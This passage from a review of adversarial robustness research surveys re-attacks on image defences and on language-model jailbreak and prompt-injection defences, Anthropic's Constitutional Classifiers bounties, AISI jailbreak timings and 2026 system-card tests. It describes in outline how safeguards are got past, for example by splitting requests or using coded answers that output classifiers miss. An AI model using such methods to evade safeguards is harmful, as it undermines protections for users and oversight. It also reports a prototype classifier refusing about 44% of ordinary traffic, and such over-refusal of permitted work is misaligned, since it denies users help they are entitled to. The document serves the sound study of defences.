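| ImageNet, adversarial training (Wang and colleagues) | Compute, through a larger network only | About 2.3 points more robust accuracy |
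| ImageNet, adversarial training (Wang and colleagues) | Compute, through network, data and training length | About 8.3 points more robust accuracy |
| ImageNet, mostly ordinary training (Zimmerli and colleagues) | Parameters | 12.5 points lower attack success |
| ImageNet, mostly ordinary training (Zimmerli and colleagues) | Training pictures | 0.5 points lower attack success |
| Film reviews, ordinary training (Howe and colleagues) | Parameters | About 25 points lower attack success |
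| Word lengths, ordinary training (Howe and colleagues) | Parameters | No clear change |

These figures come from attacks of different strengths, so a larger number doesn't necessarily mean more progress. Zimmerli and colleagues used fixed alterations, which are much easier to resist than attacks that search for a model's weaknesses. The film-review figure depends on how many rounds GCG ran, and a longer attack would have given a different slope. The ImageNet figures from adversarial training are modest, but they hold against a strong attack with full access to the network.

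Comparing image and text results directly is even harder. Attacks on image classifiers have a fixed limit on the size of every change, while the text experiments limited the number of added tokens. Attack success rates also exclude inputs that the model got wrong before the attack, while robust accuracy includes them. Most of the controlled results for text come from binary classifiers. Nobody has published a scaling law for jailbreaks of chat models that varies model size, adversarial training and attack budget as carefully as the CIFAR-10 study varied networks and images.

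### Robustness as a by-product of capability

Many researchers once expected capable models to become robust without special effort. This was reasonable, because scale had improved many other abilities that nobody trained for directly. Zimmerli and colleagues still call it conventional wisdom that larger datasets and better training methods should make models harder to fool.

Scaling has made models more robust to ordinary variation, such as blur, unusual photographs and changes of style, but mostly not to attackers who adapt to the model. Large vision-language models still lose most of their accuracy to attacks designed for other models, and larger text classifiers are only sometimes more robust. Zaremba and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis in which models with more pretraining compute did worse on jailbreak benchmarks.

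Capability can also help the attacker. In some of the arithmetic tests, a model that reasoned very little resisted the attack because it couldn't work out the wrong answer the attacker wanted. With a little more reasoning, it could work out that answer, and the attack succeeded more often. The success rate fell again as reasoning increased further. Howe and colleagues note that attacks that put many examples in the prompt are often more successful against larger models, which are better at learning from examples.

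Hendrycks's 2022 view that general advances barely help was therefore close to right for models without adversarial training, but too pessimistic for adversarially trained ones. Bigger networks and web-scale data added 11.4 points on ImageNet, and certified networks have also kept improving with size, up to a billion parameters. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) had already found that networks considered deep by ordinary standards were too shallow for adversarial training.

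Safety training may also explain some apparent benefits of size in chat models. In Howe and colleagues' study, larger models were consistently more robust on only one task, refusing harmful requests, and all the Qwen2.5 models in that test had received safety training. The researchers think the larger models learned more from it, as they did from adversarial training.

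## Re-attacking published defences

Most robustness figures for a new defence come from the people who designed it. In a re-evaluation, other researchers study how the defence works, build an attack for it and report how much of the claimed robustness remains. A successful attack is more conclusive than a failed one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack refutes a defence, but a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

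### Why weak defences look strong

Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the picture. Values of 118 and 119 both become 112, so a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero. An attack that follows the gradient then has no direction to move in. But the usual permitted change of 8 can still raise 118 to 126, which rounds to 128. The defence makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove them.

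Athalye and colleagues call this an obfuscated gradient. To get around it, they run the whole defence forwards but leave out the rounding when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but good enough to guide an attack over many steps.

Randomness causes a similar problem. If a defence adds fresh noise each time, the gradient from one run may exploit a weakness that is gone in the next. The attacker can instead follow the average gradient over many runs,

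average over r of ∇L(f_r(x), y)

where r stands for the random choices in one run. Researchers call this expectation over transformation (EOT). A third cause is a long chain of computation, such as a loop that cleans the picture repeatedly, in which gradients can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control.

Hidden gradients have typical symptoms. For example, an attack with no limit on the size of its changes should always succeed, so if it doesn't, the attack is faulty. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence with randomness can pass the usual checklist of five symptoms and still appear robust because its gradients are hidden.

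### The re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that lacked certificates but were claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks reduced accuracy to 0% for four of these, to 5% and 9% for two others, and to 55% for the last, which was tested only on handwritten digits. The other two defences used adversarial training, and the better known of them kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of about 8/255.

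By 2020, nearly all teams that proposed a defence also tried an adaptive attack on it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen such defences from leading conferences, using known techniques. The original teams had often reused an attack built for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. All but one of the teams agreed that the new attacks worked, and the last didn't reply. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so they aren't a random sample, but they chose them before attacking, so they couldn't have picked only the defences that broke.

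No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, which is a reason to be cautious about any fixed test, including AutoAttack.

### Diffusion purification

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, the best-known form of diffusion purification. DiffPure adds enough noise to an image to mask the attack but not the subject, then removes the noise in many small steps. Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 5.4 points more than the best adversarially trained network of the same design without extra data.

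"Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification" (2022) tried to attack its own defence, DiffPure, using exact gradients. Computing these normally requires storing every denoising step, which takes too much memory, so the paper used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. This method is exact in theory, but numerical errors build up in practice.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the full purification process with one that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, so they could compute its gradient directly. They combined this with PGD and EOT, and DiffPure's accuracy fell to 46.84%. AutoAttack, the standard test, left accuracy at 63.60% with the same kind of gradient, so it would have missed much of the weakness. *DiffAttack* (2023) reduced accuracy to almost the same figure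 as Lee and Kim's attack, using a different method.

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) then found errors in the gradient code of several earlier attacks. They also objected to judging an attack by a single purification, since an attacker whose attempt fails by chance can often submit the same picture again. The table shows DiffPure's results on CIFAR-10.

| Test | What counts as a correct answer | Accuracy |
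|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, AutoAttack | One purified copy | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, PGD with EOT | One purified copy | 46.84% |
| *DiffAttack* | One purified copy | 46.88% |
| Kassis and colleagues, AutoAttack with corrected gradients | All of ten purified copies | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues, the same attack | A majority of ten purified copies | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues, perceptual attack | A majority of 128 purified copies | 3.13% |

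(Kassis and colleagues used a larger classifier for these tests than the others did.)

The 39.45% figure seems the fairest estimate for a sensible version of the defence. It is far below the 70% or more that the best adversarially trained classifiers achieve, though well above zero. The 17.19% figure is the right estimate for a system that lets users resubmit images and purifies each one only once.

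The perceptual attack changes neighbouring pixels smoothly and limits the visible difference, but it ignores the 8/255 limit. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2019 that an attack outside a defence's stated threat model is useful research but doesn't break the defence. By that rule, the 3.13% result doesn't refute the original 8/255 claim, though it does count against Nie and colleagues' further claim that DiffPure protects against unseen kinds of attack. Adversarial training did no better against the same attack, which cut one adversarially trained classifier's accuracy to 0.78%.

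MimicDiffusion, a later purifier, lost even more robust accuracy. It builds a new image from pure noise and uses the input image only as a guide. Its designers reported 92.67% robust accuracy, which should have raised suspicion because it is higher than the estimate for people. Their test left out the only path by which the input affects the result, so the attack had no useful gradient. Kassis and colleagues restored that path and measured 25.78% robust accuracy by majority vote.

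These mistakes lasted partly because good tests take a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that an attack on a weaker purifier, with only nine denoising steps, processed 16 images a day on one A100 processor. At that rate, the full CIFAR-10 test set would take about 625 days. Kassis and colleagues tested 256 images, so the 39.45% figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points. *ADBM* (2024) also describes the earlier re-evaluations of DiffPure as too weak.

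Some researchers now test new purifiers against such attacks from the start. *TARO* (2026) includes the perceptual attack from *DiffBreak* in its first evaluation. Two standard purifiers scored 0.0%, while the new method was substantially more robust. This is better practice than in 2022, but the test used only 64 images and an attack that Kassis and colleagues had designed for older purifiers. Tramèr and colleagues criticised this reliance on attacks designed for earlier defences, so an outside team still needs to attack the new method.

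### Ensemble everything everywhere

Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) proposed a defence that seemed to avoid both adversarial training and slow purification. The defence makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds noise, and feeds them together into one network. It then combines predictions from many of the network's layers using a rule called CrossMax. CrossMax first rescales the scores so that no layer or class can dominate. It then gives each class its third-highest score across the layers, so one or two fooled layers shouldn't decide the outcome.

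Without adversarial training, the defence had a reported robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. When the researchers started from a plain grey image and changed it until the network recognised some class, the result often looked like that class to people. This property is unusual but common in robust networks, so it suggested that the defence's gradients were meaningful.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that CrossMax and the defence's randomness were hiding the gradients. Their main technique was to attack a version of the network that averages the layers' predictions instead of using CrossMax, then try the resulting images on the real defence. In the table below, each row from the third onward adds something to the PGD attack in the row above it.

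| Attack, at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average gradients over random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The sample was only 100 images, but a drop of 50 points on CIFAR-10 is far too large to be chance. Zhang and colleagues trained these networks with the public code because Fort and Lakshminarayanan hadn't released the larger ones behind their best figures. The 72% network has therefore not been tested this way.

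The first version of the re-evaluation was also wrong. It reported almost no surviving robustness, but Fort found that the attack code measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's image instead of the original, so the total change could reach 160/255 after 20 rounds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the bug and published the corrected figures above. They now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program.

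In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort reports a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence. Even if confirmed, that is less than half of the 48% originally claimed.

### Why adversarial training has mostly held

Adversarial training generates new attacks against the current network at every step, so the network is trained against attacks that adapt to it. The finished classifier also has no added randomness or cleaning loop, so ordinary gradient attacks work on it as intended. PGD and AutoAttack therefore usually give results within a few points of each other on these classifiers, whereas different attacks on the 2024 ensemble gave results 50 points apart.

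Adversarial training can fail if the attack used in training is weak. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the training attack couldn't reliably find adversarial examples against the added defences.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts adversarial training as empirically robust, but lists three drawbacks: it scales poorly with model size, doesn't transfer to other kinds of attack, and reduces clean accuracy. The perceptual attack is a good example of the failure to transfer. The claim about scaling seems overstated, since billion-parameter networks have given the best ImageNet results, although they are expensive to train.

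### Twelve language-model defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-attacked published language-model defences, as earlier re-evaluations had done for image defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They argue that testing had got worse, because most defences were tested only against a fixed list of old attacks or a generic attack program given little compute.

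They re-attacked twelve defences. Some protect against jailbreaks. Others protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something a model reads for its user, such as an email, so that the model acts against the user. There were four kinds of attacker, each of which proposed attacks, scored them and improved the best:

- Gradient attacks adjust the prompt using the model's gradients. The team used these on only one defence, because they are still unreliable for text.
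- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks, with rewards based on how the defended system responds.
- Search uses a language model to rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per task.
- Human attackers, more than 500 of them, competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

The table shows the highest success rate any automated attack achieved against each defence. For defences that can protect different models, the figure is for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

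| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety instruction | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Changes the model's internal activity on harmful text | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 100% |
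| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI | Screens text with a separate model | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Screens text with a separate model | 94% |
| Model Armor | Screens text with a separate model | 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret test task | Bypassed in every case |
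| MELON | Runs the task again with a different request and compares the actions | 89% |

Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. For MetaSecAlign, for example, the rate was 2% on a fixed set of attacks. The benchmarks differ, so the table doesn't give a ranking of the defences, but it leaves little doubt that the original tests were far too easy.

The results also depend on the underlying model. The fixed attacks never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so they can't show whether a defence helps that model. Search succeeded 75% of the time against undefended GPT-5 Mini, but only 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Each figure comes from about 80 tasks, so differences this large are probably not due to chance.

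Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness, which fits the results for Gemini but not those for GPT-5 Mini. They expect that a larger attack budget would also break GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't try one. With PIGuard's protection, GPT-5 Mini completed only 54% of ordinary tasks, down from 72%. Spotlighting caused no such drop.

### Circuit Breakers

Andy Zou and colleagues introduced Circuit Breakers in 2024 as an alternative to training a model to refuse. Jailbreaks can bypass that training, so their method targets the internal activity that produces harmful text, regardless of the prompt.

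The trainer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and compares its internal activity, h₀, with the activity h of the model in training. The training makes two quantities small:

on harmful text: max(0, cos(h, h₀))

on harmless text: ‖h − h₀‖

The cosine is 1 when the two activities point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training on the first quantity therefore pushes the model's activity on harmful text into a direction unrelated to the original, while the second keeps everything else as it was. If a jailbreak gets the model to start a harmful answer, the answer should turn into nonsense. Zou and colleagues claimed that this worked even against powerful attacks not used in training.

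The reinforcement-learning attack of Nasr and colleagues succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests they tried, so by this measure the model had none of the robustness claimed for it. The attacker needed the probability the model assigned to a chosen harmful answer, which many commercial services don't reveal, but not the model's parameters or gradients. It also had the original paper's description of the method. Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand, because attackers trained this way sometimes learn to exploit flaws in the scoring program instead of the model.

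The 100% is the share of requests that eventually got a harmful answer, not the share of attempts that worked. For each request, the attacker ran 32 sessions of five tries and learned from the results. Nobody measured how many more tries the defended model took than an undefended one, so Circuit Breakers may still slow an attacker down.

Nasr and colleagues say the three trained defences failed because they learned from attacks that were fixed in advance or too weak. The same approach had failed for images before researchers began optimising attacks inside the training loop.

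### How much computing power to allow the attacker

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence works, not how many resources an attacker needs to break it. This is their reply to the objection that real attackers don't have the budgets of leading AI companies. Security researchers usually assume a well-funded attacker who knows the design. Some defences legitimately rely on the amount of computation needed to break them, as encryption does. But a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day isn't secure in the way good encryption is, which would take more computation to break than anyone can perform.

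This is a good reply to anyone who claims that a defence is robust. It is less convincing as a guide to what a company should use, because making an attack take days instead of minutes would stop many people, and companies can combine several safeguards.

The search attacks needed few queries. Against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries. Spotlighting raised this to 14, MELON to 20 and PIGuard to 46. The highest median for any combination of model and defence was 110. These medians exclude the tasks on which search failed, so they understate the average effort, but an ordinary attacker could easily make that many queries.

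The information given to the attackers is a more serious concern than their computing power. Search attacks on a screening model had access to that model's confidence score, which a real attacker usually can't see. Against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, success rose from 76% to 95% when the attacker knew how the defence worked. But the human competitors beat every defence they faced without knowing which one was in place, or whether there was one.

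The amount of computation an attack needs protects image purifiers slightly better. An attack that gets through 16 images a day takes an hour and a half per image. That is slow for a researcher with 10,000 test images, but only a small obstacle for someone who needs to get a single picture past a filter.

### People and programs as attackers

Programs are much better than people at attacking image models, because they can compute how thousands of colour values should change and adjust them all in tiny steps. Text doesn't allow tiny steps, because replacing one word can change a model's response unpredictably. GCG, the best-known gradient attack on language models, typically makes about 256,000 queries to optimise a 20-token string. A skilled person can often find a jailbreak in far fewer attempts by working out what kind of request the model will accept.

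Nasr and colleagues compared people with their search program on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the program succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the people, since hundreds of them took part and the program ran only once on each combination. Of the three competitors who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

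In 2025, human experts therefore did only slightly better than a single run of the program. The program used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks, and newer models may well have closed that gap. For now, testing a defence only with programs is incomplete.

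## Expert red teaming and safeguards in deployed systems

Nasr and colleagues attacked published defences one at a time. Companies usually combine several, so an attacker has to get past a deployed model's training, the filters around it and the staff who look for abuse. Red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses before criminals do, can test these protections together. They often report how many hours it took to break the system, as well as how many attempts succeeded.

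### Layers of defence

The innermost layer is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Companies add safeguard classifiers around it, which are separate models that check the user's input, the model's output, or both. Google (2026) also adds system instructions that apply only in certain situations. Another layer deals with accounts instead of single messages. OpenAI searches for abuse outside the live conversation and applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky. When someone finds a jailbreak, the company can update its classifiers to block it for all users of the hosted model.

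Layered safeguards help most when the layers fail on different attacks. Three layers that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a thousand if their failures were independent. In practice, the same well-disguised request can get past both the model and the classifier that screens it.

Bans and query limits apply the 2021 list's idea of defending a model against attackers who can make only a few queries. An attacker who needs thousands of attempts will set off the classifiers many times and may lose the account, although the model itself is no harder to fool. The defence is weaker if the attacker can easily open new accounts, practise on another model or copy someone else's jailbreak.

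Account monitoring also means that users give up some privacy. The commentator Zvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users of Anthropic's Fable 5 have to accept 30 days of data retention.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of safeguard classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed to stop universal jailbreaks for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They reasoned that an occasional leaked answer matters much less than a method that works nearly every time, because a non-expert building a weapon needs detailed, reliable answers to most of the questions that come up and can't check whether the answers are right.

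Training starts with a "constitution", a written list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes requests and answers for every category. The researchers multiply these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and they have a model invent further attacks. They also include harmless conversations to reduce false alarms. To cover a new danger, they can change the list and generate new examples.

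One classifier reads the user's input. The other reads the answer as the model writes it and predicts, after each token, whether the complete answer will be harmful. Its training minimises

λ · L_next + sum over t of L(y, p_t)

Here y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, p_t is the predicted probability of harm after t tokens, and L is the prediction error. L_next is the usual error in predicting the next token, and λ sets its weight. In use, the system stops the answer as soon as p_t passes a threshold and can't reverse that decision. Training therefore gradually replaces p_t with the highest probability predicted so far.

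Anthropic tested a prototype with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that made the model answer ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unrestricted model's answer. No report succeeded on all ten questions, though nine reports succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report succeeded on more than five.

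The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so few people would have wanted to use it. The grading was imperfect too. In many of the best reports, red teamers had reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless, or had elicited very long answers that earned points through their length. One apparent universal jailbreak was actually a software fault that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

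Sharma and colleagues later replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts against different combinations of safeguards.

| Protection | Attack success rate per prompt |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Refusal training | About 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the unprotected model gave few harmful answers, probably because participants had softened many of their requests. The classifiers still made far more difference than refusal training.

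Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, with smaller classifiers designed to block help with chemical weapons. In tests on types of automated jailbreak absent from the training data, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to under 5%. They increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for harmless chemistry questions.

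To estimate how much the classifiers would hinder a real project, the researchers treated it as a series of independent steps. Their most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. At that 60% success rate, an attacker who needed a full answer at each of ten steps would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. This helps show why partial protection could matter, but real attackers can look up missing steps elsewhere, and partial answers may be enough for some of them.

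### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the research, reports that 339 people got past at least one question, spending about 3,700 hours between them. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

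Two conditions made the challenge easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it could normally have patched them. However, a well-funded attacker could spend far more than a week on the problem. Participants in the earlier bounty found no universal jailbreak, but that was evidence only about what they could do against a very strict filter, and a larger crowd soon broke a version of the defence.

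### The successor system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses in the older design. Attackers could break a request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, or have it answer in coded language that made sense only alongside the question. The output classifier checked answers without the question, so it missed the coded ones. These disguises also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 74.2% to 49% under one such attack and to 32.3% under another.

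The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the question. This required 50% more compute, so they added a less compute-intensive classifier that checks all traffic and passes only suspicious conversations to the exchange classifier.

In the final version, the first check is a linear probe. It computes a harm score as a single weighted sum of the internal activations that the guarded model already produces for every token. In the researchers' example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations.

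Training a probe to judge unfinished answers is awkward, because a harmful answer and a harmless one can begin with the same words. Cunningham and colleagues average the raw score over 16 tokens to get z_t, then weight the error at each token by

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / (sum over all tokens s of exp(z_s / τ))

They set τ to 1. If a harmful answer has scores of −5, −5 and 3 at three points, the last score gets over 99.9% of the weight. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless answer, the same rule puts nearly all the weight on any confident false alarm.

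When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the conversation, and the system combines the two scores. The classifier ran on about 5.5% of traffic in a month-long trial on real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table compares the successive designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers at least half as detailed as an unrestricted model's on more than five of eight questions.

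| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Refusals on real traffic | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

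The cost clearly fell, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the last system's one vulnerability in 198,000 queries is little evidence. If the first and last systems were equally robust, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in seven. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a gap at least that large from the first system would appear by chance less than one time in twenty. So reading the question and answer together probably helps, but these tests can't show that the last system is more robust than the two before it.

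Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. Their best attack worked on at least six, which would meet FAR.AI's 75% threshold, so the finding of no universal jailbreak depends partly on a strict definition of "universal". Expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the version with two exchange classifiers, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

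### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests companies' safeguards with its own experts. According to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The answers its experts extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

AISI compared how long experts took to jailbreak two unnamed leading models, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests about biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

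Much of this protection covers only a few subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies (2025) gave jailbreak times of about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies also gave times ranging from about 30 minutes to five hours for recent models from different developers.

AISI attributes these differences mainly to how much work a company puts into its defences. Attacks from a public contest run with the security company Gray Swan support this view, because capability, as measured by GPQA scores, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to them. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it can interpret a language or code that the classifier guarding it can't.

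The seven-hour figure is now a year old. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a program exists, the time an expert needs to break a system by hand is a weaker measure of its protection, because others with the program can repeat the attack without redoing the inventor's work.

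### System cards in 2026

System cards, the safety documents that companies publish with new models, now include jailbreak tests, but these tests often cover different parts of the system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers jailbreaks of the model without its production classifiers. This isolates the effect of training but doesn't show how hard the complete system is to break.

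On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card's fixed prompts came from programs that had attacked OpenAI's older models, which puts those models at a disadvantage. In a second, more informative test, attackers adapt to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt within a set budget. Astra also did better than its predecessors on this test, against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training.

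Gray Swan tested Astra's resistance to prompt injection, with safeguards on, using 1,810 attacks selected from public contests in early 2026. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own automated test of prompt injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts would be about 3%, so the contest attacks seem to have been harder to resist. The contest results are probably a better measure of what skilled people can do.

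Anthropic releases its strongest models in two forms, Fable and Mythos. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the two are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. When the classifiers on the earlier Fable 5 detected cyber use, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead. A false alarm therefore gave the user a weaker answer, which is less annoying than a refusal.

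According to early figures in SecurityWeek, at most 5% of Fable 5 sessions included such a switch. That upper limit is much higher than the 0.05% of queries that the Sonnet 4.5 system would have refused, although one session can contain many queries. Zvi called the range of biology questions that cause a switch "sometimes comically" broad.

Before the launch, a bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Shortly afterwards, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, but Anthropic disputed that this was a real jailbreak (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). Anthropic later published a list of the cyber harms its classifiers are and aren't meant to stop, along with a draft scale of jailbreak severity. An agreed scale would help because "jailbroken" can mean anything from one rude answer to reliable help with a cyberattack.

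The evidence for Google is thinner. Future AGI's *Breaking Gemini (Defender's View)* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that Gemini 4 Argon added real-time screening in October. FAR.AI tested the older Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, before this change.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the same test found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, and somebody has since found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. The $14,000 figure therefore applies only to FAR.AI's method, and a skilled attacker might pay less.

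### What hours measure

A system that blocks 99.5% of the testers' prompts is still easy to break if the remaining 0.5% includes a jailbreak that anyone can find online. Measuring how long an expert takes to break the system accounts for this, because an expert will try the known jailbreaks first. This measure also accounts for attacks that adapt to the defence, and it can cover the whole system at once.

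But each measurement is very imprecise. If an expert is equally likely to find a jailbreak in any hour of searching, a single search that took seven hours is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true average anywhere from about 2 to 276 hours. AISI's fortyfold difference is large enough that luck alone would rarely explain it, even with one search per model, but luck could easily explain a difference between five and seven hours.

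The figures also depend on whether they count one participant's hours or everyone's. The participant who found the one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's final system took 30 hours, but all the participants together spent 1,736 hours. The 30 hours are a rough guide to how long a talented attacker needs, and the 1,736 to how many hours of work a company should expect to pay for if it hires a crowd. Comparing one study's individual time with another's total would be badly misleading.

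Experts are scarce, and they get faster with practice and better tools. If their times rise anyway, the defences have probably improved by more than the raw times indicate. However, Anthropic chose the questions, the grader and the definition of success in its own tests, and had a commercial interest in the result. AISI is more independent, but its best-known comparison covers biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. Franco's automated tests of Fable 5.1 found far more failures on requests about psychological manipulation than on average.

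The focus on biology and cybersecurity is reasonable because misuse there could do the most damage. AISI also notes that a subject with few legitimate uses is easier to block without disrupting honest users. A long time-to-break for biology is therefore poor evidence about how a model will handle fraud or harassment.

### Secrecy and the attacker's costs

Layered defences are even harder to study from outside than a closed model alone, because a researcher whose prompt fails often can't tell which layer stopped it. Sharma and colleagues left some details of their method out of the paper to protect the system. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that a defence should hold even when the attacker knows how it works. Image defences often looked strong until outsiders could examine them closely, and secret safeguards may have similar weaknesses.

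The usual reply is that security in practice means making attacks harder. Banks and email providers also hide some of their fraud checks, ban suspicious accounts and patch weaknesses as they appear. By that standard, an increase from 10 minutes with a known trick to seven hours of expert work is progress, especially since AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

Seven hours is still a tiny part of the time it would take to build a biological weapon, so the delay would hardly discourage a capable and determined group. Such a group might not even need a universal jailbreak if it lacked only a few answers. The safeguards probably help most by stopping people with little skill or patience and by making repeated misuse easier to notice. Those benefits are worth having, but they don't justify keeping outsiders from checking companies' claims. Companies could give independent testers access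 to each layer separately without publishing the details.

AISI argues that if safeguards make the most capable models hard to misuse, governments and companies have time to prepare before the same abilities become cheap and widely available. How much time they have depends on how soon models without such safeguards catch up.

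## Fine-tuning experiments and open-weight models

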